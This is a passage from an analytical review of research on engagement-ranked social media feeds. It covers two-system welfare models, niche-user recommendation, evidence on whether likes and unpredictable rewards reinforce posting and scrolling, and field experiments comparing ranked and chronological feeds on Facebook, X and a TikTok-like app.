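Long sessions can also be a good sign, so session length alone is not a reliable measure of welfare. In the example, the user stays for 19 posts on the feed with p = 0.9, nine of them unwanted, and welfare is 11. On a feed with p = 0.5 and q = 0.944, the user also stays for 19 posts, but only one is unwanted and welfare is 35.

Platforms influence v, q and p only indirectly, by changing features of the content such as its topics or mix of sources, and a change may affect all three. Kleinberg and his co-authors call the set of combinations that a platform can reach its content manifold, and whether engagement is a good guide to welfare depends on the shape of that set. If the available changes make posts better, so that v and q rise while p stays at zero, engagement and welfare rise together. If the changes affect only moreishness, any increase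 in engagement reduces the user's welfare.

Many changes probably do some of each, since posts that grab people's attention are often more enjoyable too. Suppose v = 3 + p, with q and W as before. Session length and welfare then both rise with moreishness until p reaches about 0.68, where sessions average 12 posts and welfare is 24.7. Beyond that, engagement becomes a bad guide to welfare, because sessions keep getting longer while welfare falls. The user quits at p = 0.97, when a session runs to almost 40 posts.

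Higher engagement can mean lower welfare even when users have no impulsive side. A platform might replace one short, clear instructional video with a long series that covers the same material. If the value per item drops from 3 to 1.5 and q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, with p = 0, the session doubles from 10 items to 20 and welfare halves from 20 to 10. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* proves that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it is either more moreish than the best content or has a higher q and a lower value per item. If no post is very moreish and all posts have about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

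Whether a chronological feed is better for the user in this model therefore depends on how much ranking raises p and how much it raises the value of a post. Suppose a chronological feed lowers p to 0.5 but halves the value of a post to 1.5, because it no longer picks out the good ones. With q still at 0.9, the user's welfare is 4, which is worse than the 11 from a ranked feed with p = 0.9 but better than the 1 from a ranked feed with p = 0.95.

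### Ways to test the two-system model

A platform could test several of the model's predictions. It could survey people after each session to see whether longer sessions left them more satisfied. When v is more than twice W, as in the example, satisfaction should keep rising with session length if q is higher than p, but should start to fall past a certain length if p is higher than q. Autoplay should also increase viewing most for the most moreish content. If turning it on increased viewing of celebrity gossip far more than of science videos, that would suggest that gossip relies more on system 1.

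Break reminders offer a sharper test of the model, which treats a break as a post that has little value and neither appeals to system 1 nor satisfies system 2's appetite for content. Suppose one item in ten is a break, with v = 0, p = 0 and q = 1. In the feed with p = 0.95, the session drops from 29 items to 17 and welfare rises from 1 to 13. In the feed with p = 0.5, the session hardly changes and welfare falls from 19 to 18. Breaks should therefore cut viewing sharply where the content is moreish and make little difference elsewhere.

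*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a different result from a field experiment in which a large short-video platform ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night and overall use both rose, and the increase lasted. The paper proposes, with supporting data, that the campaign changed what people saw and so produced new kinds of responses, from which the recommender learned to match videos to users better. Kleinberg and his co-authors exclude this possibility by assuming that the platform doesn't update the content in response to the user. The experiment doesn't refute their account of impulse, but it makes breaks a much less reliable test on any platform that keeps learning. It also doesn't establish whether the extra viewing made people better or worse off.

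Users behave in much the same way if the model's assumption that interest ends abruptly is replaced by one in which each post is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The assumption that p stays constant throughout a visit is more of a problem, because a ranked feed puts its strongest posts first. The paper's justification is that sessions are short compared with the supply of suitable posts, which is more plausible for a video app drawing on the whole network than for a feed of a few dozen friends. The model also requires users to judge correctly, on average, what a visit will be worth. Someone who keeps underestimating how long they will stay could go on visiting at a p of 0.96 and be worse off each time.

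The model's most important assumption is the value judgement that only system 2's preferences count as the user's real interests, so the pleasure that system 1 takes in a post adds nothing to welfare. This fits a person who looks up at midnight and wishes they had gone to bed, but it fits less well for someone who enjoyed the extra half-hour and only feels that they ought to regret it. If the model counted half a unit of pleasure from each unwanted post, welfare at p = 0.95 would be 10.5 instead of 1, and raising p would still do harm, but much less.

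### When most users like something else

Optimising for engagement can also serve users badly when they know what they want and act on it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that most users visit for popular items, while a minority much prefers niche ones. On each visit, the platform shows a set of items, and the user picks the one they like best or does something else. The platform doesn't know at first which group a user belongs to, but can learn from their choices.

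When niche fans are rare enough, a feed maximises engagement by showing everyone only popular items. A simplified example shows how this can reduce user welfare. Suppose that 98 users in 100 like only popular posts and two are niche fans. The feed shows ten posts per visit. Each popular post has a 30% chance of appealing to any user, and a click on it is worth 1 to that user. A niche post has a 30% chance of appealing to a niche fan, who then prefers it to anything else on the screen and gets 49 from it. Nobody else clicks on niche posts.

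| What the platform shows | Clicks per 100 visits | Welfare per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten popular posts to everyone | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Nine popular posts and one niche post to everyone | 96.0 | 124.8 |
| Ten posts of the kind each user prefers | 97.2 | 190.5 |

Replacing one of ten popular posts with a niche post lowers the chance that at least one popular post appeals to a user only from 97.2% to 96.0%. The platform loses 1.2% of its clicks, while welfare rises by 28%. Once the platform has learned which users are niche fans, it recovers all the lost clicks and welfare nearly doubles. But a platform that counts only clicks has no reason to start showing niche posts, because it counts a click worth 49 the same as a click worth 1.

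Besbes and colleagues propose a remedy that follows this logic, a policy they call PEAR. It first recommends a mixture of popular and niche items, then uses each person's choices to decide what to show next. In the settings they report, PEAR lowers engagement by 0.011% to 10.6% and raises users' welfare by 29.3% to 53.7%. The loss of engagement shrinks as the platform gives more weight to future visits, because the mixed recommendations then take up a smaller share of the period that matters to the platform.

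These gains depend heavily on how much the minority cares. The model sets the value of niche content to each fan at (1 − f)/f, where f is the share of niche fans, so the value rises as fans become rarer. In the example, f is 2% and the value is 49. The two niche fans can then gain as much in total as the other 98 users, so ignoring them loses half of the possible welfare. If each fan got only 2 from a niche post, showing everybody one would lower total welfare slightly, from 97.2 to 96.6, and even perfect knowledge of people's tastes would raise it only to 99.1. Some people care intensely about obscure subjects, but that intensity need not increase with rarity.

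Unlike the two-system model, this one assumes that people choose what is best for them from the options on the screen and never tire of it. It therefore predicts that adding a few niche posts to new users' feeds would reduce engagement only slightly, make a small group much more satisfied, and leave everyone else about as satisfied as before. The average survey score might barely change. The two-system model, by contrast, predicts that more moreish content could leave most users worse off.

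A platform can serve a minority of its users badly even if it isn't designed to maximise engagement. *Can Users Fix Algorithms* (2025) studies a recommender that is designed to learn everyone's preferences but explores too little. For efficiency, such a system can ignore patterns that explain only a small part of the data, including the minority's tastes. Under the paper's conditions, every majority user gets their favourite item, while minority users get popular items they don't like. Replacing engagement with a better target wouldn't fix this on its own, because the system would still have too little information about the minority. The paper shows that majority users can sometimes help by deliberately giving high ratings to niche items. A chronological feed also avoids the problem for people who already follow niche accounts, because it shows them those accounts' posts without needing to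 learn their preferences.

### Why ranking by reflective value can backfire

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) argues that ranking by what system 2 values, as the two-system model might suggest, can leave users worse off than ranking by clicks. The paper distinguishes an item's enrichment, the inherent value a person gets from it, from its temptation, its immediate pull. In its model, people choose by a weighted mixture of the two, and they can always choose something off the platform instead. For example, one of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

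Suppose a user weights enrichment at one quarter and temptation at three quarters, and the alternative to the platform is online gambling.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Lecture | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science video | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |

If the platform recommends only the lecture, the user gambles instead and gets an enrichment of 1. Recommending only the cat video would give 2, and recommending only the popular science video would give 5. Recommending all three gives 2, because the user picks the cat video. If the alternative is revising for an exam rather than gambling, with an enrichment of 10, a temptation of 2 and a choice score of 4, either the cat video or the popular science video would draw the user away from revising. The platform then does the most good by recommending only the lecture,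 which the user will turn down in order to revise.

In Anwar and colleagues' simulations, recommending by clicks did better for users than recommending by enrichment alone when the alternatives off the platform were less enriching and more tempting than the items on it. Their method, which weighs an item's enrichment against the chance that the user will choose it, did better than both. They say their results apply more to YouTube and Netflix than to X or Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing. But users of any feed can close it and do something else, so the alternatives matter there too.

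### Rational users and rival platforms

In the two-system model, users waste time because of an internal conflict. Hébert and Zhong reach a similarly bleak result for a user without this conflict, on a platform that sends rare but very informative items. In their worked example, a visit is worth 0.24 when the user chooses how information arrives, 0.02 when items are rarer and more precise, and zero under the policy that maximises engagement.

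Observers could tell the two accounts apart by offering people time limits. A user with an impulsive side may want one, while a rational user who can leave at the right moment has no use for it. The rational account's prediction of harm also depends more on its assumptions. In one example from the 2026 version of Hébert and Zhong's paper, information can only reach the user gradually, without sudden revelations, and the user gets the best possible outcome. They also find that the harm depends on how the platform earns money. If it profits only from attention to material that is irrelevant to the user's decision, such as advertisements, it may supply exactly the useful information the user would have chosen and mix in the irrelevant material.

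All these models involve a single platform, whereas *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models competition between platforms of unequal strength, some of whose users don't take into account the harm that content does them. In this model, competition never produces the best outcome for users. When people leave the dominant platform for its rival, the platforms can respond by showing more harmful content, which leaves users worse off. In the two-system model, users who quit at least signal that something is wrong, but a company facing a rival may respond to that signal by making its feed worse.

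### The missing reinforcement schedule

Neither the two-system model nor the popular-and-niche model contains a reinforcement schedule. In the two-system model, only the average value of a post matters. A feed in which every post is worth 3 gives the same welfare and session length as one in which half the posts are worth 6 and half are worth nothing, as long as p and q are the same. The user also does not learn from rewards. Someone on their thousandth visit is as likely to be drawn in by the next post as on their first, and a long run of dull posts does not change that likelihood. Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness lacks some features of addiction, in which past use changes how much a person gets from future use, and they leave habit formation to later work.

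In the popular-and-niche model, only the platform learns, because users' tastes stay fixed. In Hébert and Zhong's model, items arrive at unpredictable moments, much as a slot machine's payouts do, but the user waits because of what the next item is expected to be worth, not because earlier ones have strengthened a habit. Engagement ranking could therefore waste people's time even if the slot-machine comparison is wrong. To show that a feed reinforces behaviour, researchers have to find that a reward changes what the same person does afterwards.

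## Tests of whether social feeds reinforce behaviour

Most tests of reinforcement on social media measure posting, because platform records show when each post went up and how many likes it got. Researchers can check whether people post again sooner after a post gets more likes. Scrolling would be better to study, since ranking determines what appears after each swipe, but outsiders rarely get records of individual swipes. Researchers therefore know much more about how people respond to likes than to feeds.

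These tests assume that a like works as a reward. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cites a brain-imaging experiment that gives this some support. Teenagers viewing a simulated version of Instagram showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, when they looked at photographs with many likes than when they looked at photographs with few. This is a single study, and it doesn't show that likes change what people do next.

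### Whether likes bring the next post forward

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, treat someone who posts pictures as an animal with a single lever. The only choice is how soon to press it again. In their model, the net reward from a post depends on how long the user waited before making it:

net reward = likes − C/τ − R̄ × τ

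Here τ is the time since the last post, C is how much effort posting takes this user, and R̄ is the average net reward per unit of time that the user has learned to expect. The C/τ term is larger when posts are closer together, since three posts in a day are more of a chore than three posts in three days. The R̄ × τ term is the reward, in likes, that the user misses by waiting to post.

Suppose C is 4 and time is in days. If R̄ is 1, the two costs together are lowest with a wait of two days. If R̄ rises to 4, the best wait falls to one day. In general the best wait is √(C/R̄), so someone who comes to expect four times the reward should post twice as often.

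The model doesn't assume that users work this out. It draws each wait at random around a target, then adjusts the target by trial and error. For example, if a user waits longer than last time and does worse than expected, the target gets shorter. The same prediction error updates R̄.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to over one million posts by more than 4,000 people. About 850,000 of the posts came from 2,039 Instagram users who had entered a photography contest. The rest came from picture threads on three discussion forums, about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where people have less commercial reason to chase likes. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady pace, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. When an Instagram user's estimated reward rate was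 high rather than low, the gap before the next post was about 18% (around eight hours) shorter. On the forums, it was 8%, 16% and 18% shorter.

This is good evidence against the idea that people post at their own pace regardless of the response, but much weaker evidence that likes cause the change. A gardener has more flowers to photograph in June and may have more people around to admire them, so posts and likes could rise together without either causing the other. Lindström and colleagues adjusted for the weekday, the number of posts the user had made, and the likes on the last post, but none of these adjustments would remove such a seasonal effect. They also showed that adding past likes to past gaps between posts improves predictions of the next gap. This suggests that changes in likes come before changes in posting, but a shared cause could also produce that order.

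*Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?* reports an experiment that the researchers ran because it is difficult to establish cause from such records. They recruited 176 people online for a 25-minute session on a mock social network, where participants could post memes whenever they wanted. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the experimenters set the numbers. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. They posted about once every two minutes on average, so the difference was about 13 seconds.

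The experiment shows that likes can affect how fast people post, at least over a few minutes on an unfamiliar site. The effect was modest, given that the average number of likes more than tripled, from 4.5 to 14.5.

The experiment did not test whether unpredictable likes have a stronger effect than predictable ones. The number of likes varied by the same amount in both halves, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 if every whole number in the range was equally likely. Relative to the average, likes were more predictable in the half when people posted faster. The higher average may have masked any effect of unpredictability, in which case the experiment is evidence neither for nor against the slot-machine argument.

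The model likewise responds to the average rate of reward and has no term for how much rewards vary. Lindström and colleagues also point out that its main prediction, that people respond faster when rewards come at a higher rate, holds on both ratio and interval schedules, so a good fit can't show which kind a platform resembles. They did find that posting rates rise with likes and then level off, a pattern that animal researchers know best from interval schedules. This slightly weakens the comparison with slot machines, which pay by the number of pulls, a ratio schedule.

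### Habitual posters

The learning model didn't fit every user. When Lindström and colleagues grouped users by estimated learning rate, effort cost and starting pace, one of the four groups hardly responded to likes. Anderson and Wood (2023) offer a reason in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*. They argue that likes matter while people are starting out or posting occasionally, but that after enough repetition, a cue such as the sofa, a spare moment or the app's icon triggers the behaviour by itself.

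They first reanalysed the Instagram records and found that likes sped up posting more for infrequent posters than for frequent ones. But the difference was tiny, and they regard the result as preliminary for two reasons. Their measure of habit was how often someone posted, which overlaps with the outcome, the time between posts. The records also include each post's total likes but not when they arrived, so some may have come after the next post. Lindström's analysis of Instagram has the same timing problem.

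To fix both problems, Anderson and Wood tracked 121 Facebook users in real time for a week. Each participant accepted a blank profile as a friend, and research assistants used it to check the participant's page roughly every 15 minutes from 8am to 11pm, counting reactions and comments. Participants also answered questions about how automatic their posting was, such as whether they posted "without thinking". The study covered 1,907 posts.

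People with weak posting habits posted again sooner when a post received more likes and loves. Their wait was an estimated 30% shorter, roughly, for about every eight extra reactions. Among people with strong habits, reactions made no clear difference, though the estimated effect was a slightly longer wait.

The result is weaker when Anderson and Wood measure habit by how often people had posted over the past month. The difference between frequent and infrequent posters remained, but the effect of reactions on infrequent posters fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Habitual posters also had less room to respond to reactions, since they already posted quickly and got fewer reactions per post.

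The habitual posters didn't seem to know that likes had so little effect on them. Compared with less habitual posters, they rated other people's feedback as at least as important to them and predicted at least as strongly that positive feedback would make them post more. A survey that asked heavy users whether they post for likes would therefore have given a misleading picture of what prompts their next post.

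Anderson and Wood also studied a 2007 redesign of Facebook that made friends' posts more prominent and encouraged users to post. Occasional posters posted more afterwards, while the change disrupted frequent posters. Wachtel, in *Social media’s addictive loop compels users to share mindlessly*, reports that the frequent posters later regained their speed, which suggests they had formed new habits around the new layout. Since Facebook changed the whole site, other events at the time could explain part of the pattern. A later dissertation, *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, followed 400 Twitter users for two weeks and compared the rewards on each person's last post with that person's usual rewards. Very frequent posters again kept posting regardless of the response.

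Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, combined both processes in one model so they could estimate how much each contributes for each person. One part of the model sets the gap before the next post based on the user's expected likes, and the other repeats the user's recent average gap regardless of likes. A habit weight sets how much the second part counts relative to the first. If the habit part gives a gap of two days, the likes part gives one day, and the habit weight is 0.75, the model predicts a gap of 1.75 days.

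The data came from 2,696 Twitter users who had taken a wellbeing questionnaire and volunteered their account names. The researchers developed the analysis on 1,138 of these users, registered it publicly, and then repeated it on the other 1,558. Registering it before the repeat matters here because a researcher with seven candidate models and the freedom to adjust the analysis can usually find one that fits.

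In both samples, a model combining learning and habit fitted the data better than models based on a constant pace, a gradually changing pace, habit alone or learning alone. It also fitted better than Lindström's model. The two samples gave different results on whether users learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. In the registered test, the simpler version, with one learning rate for both, fitted better.

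Turner and colleagues then checked whether the real data contained a pattern that only learning would produce. They generated artificial posting records from each model and measured whether the gap before the next post shortened after a post that did better than usual. The coefficient was close to zero for models without learning, −0.011 for the hybrid and −0.050 for the pure learning model. In the real data it was −0.031, which is evidence against habit alone but also suggests that the winning hybrid underestimates how much people learn from likes. The researchers had not included this check in their registered plan.

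People who posted more often had higher habit weights, in line with Anderson and Wood. But there was no sign that they learned from likes more slowly overall, so it is probably too strong to say that habitual users ignore likes. In the version of the model with two learning rates, frequent posters adjusted less when a post did worse than expected, much as a gambler might keep playing through a losing run. This would be the paper's most interesting result for the slot-machine argument, but that version lost the model comparison in the registered sample.

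Habit weight was also slightly higher among older people and men. It had no detectable relationship with wellbeing, although Turner and colleagues cite other work in which depressed users were more sensitive to likes.

These results don't establish causation. On election night, for instance, tweets may get more likes than usual, but people also have more to tweet about. An experiment on Twitter that gave some users extra likes can better address this problem. "Habit" in the model also means only that a person's recent pace predicts the gap before their next post. Someone who tweets a photograph of the view from the train every morning would get a high habit weight, whether they do it automatically or because they enjoy it. The model also assumes a ratio schedule, in which waiting longer doesn't change how many likes a post will get.

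The findings on habit have two possible explanations. Unpredictable likes may have taught heavy users to post, and the habit may now persist without that reward, just as laboratory animals continue well-practised behaviour after a reward has lost its value. Or heavy users may never have posted for likes. To tell which is right, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first posts until they became heavy users, but these studies mostly compare people who already post a lot with people who don't. Either way, changing rewards, such as by hiding likes, may do little for the people who post most. Changing the cues that prompt them to post could do more.

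These tests barely address ranking. Turner's data run from 2011 to 2020 and combine posts from before and after Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016. Even conclusive evidence that likes reinforce posting would not show whether a ranked feed reinforces scrolling.

### Working for time on TikTok

Gunschera and colleagues came closer to scrolling by making people work for time on TikTok. They wanted to know whether TikTok produces three signs that researchers associate with drug addiction:

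- Raised wanting: the person will go to more effort to get the reward.
- A gap between wanting and liking: the person works hard for the reward without enjoying it correspondingly.
- Insensitivity to devaluation: the person keeps working for the reward after it has become less pleasant.

The distinction between wanting and liking comes from incentive sensitisation theory, which Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993. According to the theory, wanting depends on the brain's dopamine system and liking on largely separate circuits. Repeated drug use makes the wanting system increasingly sensitive, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less than they did ten years ago but be willing to walk further to buy them.

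Participants first clicked a mouse as fast as they could, so that the researchers could set the difficulty for each person. They then received a series of offers to click for two to five points. The easiest required clicking at 30% of top speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest at 90% for 17 seconds. Anyone who turned an offer down waited for the same length of time and got one point. The more points participants earned, the more of a waiting period they could supposedly spend on TikTok, with only magazines to read for the rest.

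The researchers measured wanting by fitting this model to each person's choices:

value = reward sensitivity × points − effort sensitivity × effort²

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + value))

The number α is a person's general readiness to accept an offer, beyond what the offer's points and effort explain. If an offer has a value of zero, someone with an α of 0 accepts it half the time and someone with an α of 1 accepts it 73% of the time. Gunschera and colleagues treat α as a measure of wanting. To measure liking, they asked people, as they watched, how pleasant it was.

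Experiment 1 had 95 participants aged 18 to 27, who attended two sessions about a week apart. In one they worked for access to TikTok on their own phones, and in the other for access to Netflix on a tablet. Netflix was the comparison because it is also entertaining but has fewer of the features that critics call addictive.

Experiment 2 tested 235 people aged 18 to 35 online. Of these, 122 had agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" and 113 had disagreed. Everyone did the task twice, once for ordinary TikTok and once for TikTok in greyscale without sound. They scrolled for 90 seconds before each task, so they knew what they were working for.

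The results are Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times more likely if there is a difference than if there is none, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse. Values near 1 are weak evidence for either possibility.

| Comparison | Bayes factor | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting: TikTok against Netflix | 0.341 | Weak evidence of no difference |
| Wanting: ordinary against grey, silent TikTok | 0.151 | Moderate evidence of no difference |
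| Wanting: people who feel addicted against others | 0.668 | Close to uninformative |
| Wanting–liking gap: TikTok against Netflix | 145 | Very strong evidence of a difference |
| Wanting–liking gap: people who feel addicted against others | 0.281 | Moderate evidence of no difference |
| Fall in wanting when TikTok is grey and silent: people who feel addicted against others | 1.137 | Uninformative |

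People in Experiment 1 enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix but didn't want it measurably more, so the large gap between wanting and enjoying TikTok doesn't match the standard account of addiction, in which the gap opens because wanting grows. Low enjoyment alone could produce such a gap without any change in the dopamine system. It could mean only that participants found ten minutes of recommended clips less fun than ten minutes of a programme they had picked.

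Experiment 2 fits the standard account even less well. People who felt addicted to TikTok enjoyed the ordinary version more than the others did, by about 0.41 standard deviations (Bayes factor 48), and lost more enjoyment when it turned grey and silent (Bayes factor 35). The theory predicts that they would persist more than others in working for the worse version, but a follow-up test of that prediction gave a Bayes factor of 0.108, or about nine to one against it. Scores on the Bergen scale, the most widely used questionnaire for social media addiction, were unrelated to any of the three signs. Gunschera and colleagues suggest that people who feel addicted may be unusually sensitive to the reward itself, rather than craving something they no longer enjoy.

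Experiment 1 still offers some support for criticism of TikTok, because people worked about as hard for TikTok as for something they enjoyed more. This resembles the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, where people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they get out of it, a problem that can matter even without addiction.

The evidence on wanting is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The data are compatible with TikTok raising wanting by up to 0.28 standard deviations compared with Netflix. The comparison between the two groups in Experiment 2 is not very informative. If its sign follows the same convention as the paper's other group comparisons, the estimate was in the direction of more wanting among people who felt addicted.

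More basically, the task may not measure wanting for TikTok at all. Turning the app grey and silent cut enjoyment by almost a full standard deviation, yet people in general were just as ready to work for it. It seems more likely that α was picking up something else, such as a preference for clicking over sitting and waiting or a wish to be a good participant, than that everybody, addicted or not, is insensitive to devaluation. People did pay attention to the points and the effort, because both strongly affected which offers they accepted. But a measure that doesn't change when the reward becomes much worse may not change when the reward is addictive either. The drop in value could also have shown up in the model's reward sensitivity, which is separate from α.

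Using TikTok time as the reward makes this worse. Participants had TikTok on their own phones and could open it as soon as the session ended without having earned any time, whereas a smoker in a laboratory can be kept from cigarettes. The reward was at most ten minutes in Experiment 1 and five in each half of Experiment 2. Everyone got the same amount of time however many points they earned, so the reward worked only as long as people believed what they had been told. Someone who struggles to stop using TikTok late at night might still see no reason to click rapidly for five minutes of it during the day.

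Netflix is also a demanding comparison, because if both services have trained people to want them, comparing the two might not show it. The single statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" can't diagnose addiction. Gunschera and colleagues note that they didn't test other processes involved in addiction, such as reactions to cues or the ability to hold back. Their experiments make it harder to claim that TikTok works like a drug, but they don't test the claim about slot machines, because neither experiment changed how predictable the rewards were.

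### Experiments on unpredictability itself

A direct test would keep the average reward the same and change only its predictability. To test likes, researchers might give one group exactly ten likes on every post and another group anything from none to twenty, averaging ten. To test feeds, they would show both groups the same hundred posts, twenty of them good, with the good posts in every fifth place for one group and scattered at random for the other. If the slot-machine argument is right, people with the unpredictable version should scroll for longer, come back more often, or carry on for longer after the good posts stop.

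Searches of the web and of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, found no experiment that had done this on a social feed. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* finds no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms run a variable-ratio schedule, and says that establishing it would take evidence about their design that isn't public. People often repeat the claim despite this gap. A large platform could run the feed experiment above in a week.

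Apart from the rat experiment with saccharin, the nearest evidence comes from studies of people working for other kinds of reward. In four experiments reported in 2019, Luxi Shen, Christopher Hsee and Joachim Talloen found that participants repeated an action more when the payment was uncertain than when it was certain, even if the certain payment was better. So unpredictability can reinforce human behaviour by itself. The effect appeared only when people learned immediately what they had won, which fits scrolling, where each swipe reveals the next post, better than posting, where likes arrive over hours.

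Gambling experiments, which seem an obvious source of evidence, often vary how frequently people win, and this can also change the average payout. *Why are Some Games Addictive?* (James, 2016) describes an experiment on a simulated slot machine that used different win frequencies. Raising the chance of a win from one in ten to three in ten triples the average payout unless the prizes shrink to a third of their size. Besides whether a reward comes and how big it is, an experimenter could vary when it arrives or what it is. A loot box in a video game, for example, can guarantee the player a prize but choose the prize at random. A feed may be closer to a loot box than to a machine that either pays or doesn't.

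The closest test on phones used notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues compared ordinary notifications to a slot machine and tested whether predictable delivery would be better for people. They gave 237 smartphone owners in India an app that controlled when alerts appeared. After a normal week, participants spent two weeks with alerts arriving as usual, in a batch every hour, in three batches a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm), or not at all. They could still open any app to check it.

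*Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity* compared people who received phone notifications in three batches a day with people who received them as usual or not at all. The batched group felt more attentive, less stressed, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than the group with ordinary notifications. The group with no notifications got few of these benefits and was more anxious about missing out. The paper describes batching as a move from an intermittent schedule to a fixed one.

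That description is only partly right. Three batches a day are more predictable than a stream of alerts, but they also interrupt people far less often, which could easily explain why people felt less distracted. Hourly batches are just as predictable as three a day, so the hourly group is the better guide to the effect of predictability, yet the researchers single out the three-a-day group for its benefits. The contents of each batch were also as unpredictable as before, since a 3pm batch might contain a message from a friend or only a discount offer. The benefits were also self-reported feelings, whereas a test of reinforcement needs to show a change in behaviour.

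In *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a preregistered trial with 205 participants, turning off notifications for a week changed neither how often people checked their phones nor how long they spent on them, according to phone logs. Participants felt that their checking had become less habitual, but they also worried more about missing something.

Notifications could still drive phone use despite this result, because going without them has two effects that could cancel out. People get fewer prompts to pick up the phone, but they also can no longer wait for an alert instead of looking. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the number and timing of alerts the same and changing only how reliably an alert signals something worth seeing.

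## Field experiments on live feeds

Researchers and companies have run several experiments that changed the ranking of real users' feeds. These test the effect of ranking as a whole, not of unpredictable rewards in particular. The experimenters assign feeds at random, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the feed and not to the kind of person who prefers it.

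The best-known field experiment took place during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues describe how they and Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months and left others on the default ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta could reject a study design for legal, privacy or practical reasons, but the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

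Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report an experiment that needed no help from the company. X already let users choose between the ranked For You tab and the chronological Following tab, so the researchers paid people to stick to one of them for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used For You and 24% used Following. The researchers ignored this when they assigned the tabs, which produced four groups among the 4,965 people who finished:

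| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to For You | Assigned to Following |
|---|---|---|
| For You | 1,918 stayed | 1,841 turned ranking off |
| Following | 580 turned ranking on | 626 stayed |

Comparing the two groups in the top row gives the effect of turning ranking off, and comparing the two in the bottom row gives the effect of turning it on. Most other experiments can measure only the effect of turning it off. About 85% of participants said they used their assigned tab always or most of the time.

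*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a crossover experiment with 243 X users in late 2023. After a week of normal use, a browser extension showed each participant only one of the two feed tabs for a week and only the other for the next, in random order. Comparing people with themselves helps when the sample is this small, but the extension couldn't control what they saw on their phones.

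By far the largest experiment, reported in Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), tested a non-personalised feed rather than a chronological one. It ran on an Indian app similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop. From February to December 2023, about 2 million users got a feed that ignored their own tastes, while 6 million kept the personalised one. Kalra calls the new feed random, but the system built it by giving each user a random set of preferences close to the average user's. The main analysis covers 231,814 active users who read Hindi.

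### Time spent

People used all these apps less without the usual ranking. In the Facebook experiment, those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the app each day than the average US monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological group spent about 21% less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). The volunteers were unusually heavy users, so the result may not apply to someone who looks at Facebook twice a week.

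Companies have also run similar tests. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the public results. It followed a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. The table adds Kalra's result.

| Test | What replaced the ranked feed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, in a 2018 internal document | Partly chronological feed | Time down 3% after ten days and still falling |
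| Facebook, 2020 | Chronological feed | Time down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed | Time down 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Chronological feed | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |
| TipTop, 2023 | Unpersonalised feed | Time down 35% over a month |

The longer tests tend to show larger drops, which might mean that people take a while to lose interest in a worse feed. But different companies ran the tests in different years, and Twitter's test counted posts rather than minutes. The ten-day Facebook test is better evidence, because use was still falling when it ended. Companies usually test a ranking change for only a week or two before launch, so they could miss much of the effect.

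On X, Wang and colleagues found that people loaded about 709 more posts in their week with the ranked feed than in their week with the chronological one, and liked, reposted or commented about 20 more times. Gauthier and colleagues, who asked people about their use instead of logging it, found that turning ranking on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) (95% CI 0.03 to 0.25). Turning it off lowered the measure by 0.06 SD (95% CI −0.12 to 0.01), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). Both effects could be about 0.08 SD in size, so the second result does not show that turning ranking off has no effect on engagement.

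With TipTop's random feed, the average user's monthly time on the app fell from about seven hours to four and a half. It might have risen if randomness itself kept people scrolling, as Harris told MPs and the slot-machine comparison implies. The number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212, so users went from about 35 posts an hour to 47, presumably because they skipped more. The random feed was probably both less predictable and less rewarding, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, but any extra pull from unpredictability was too weak to make up for duller posts.

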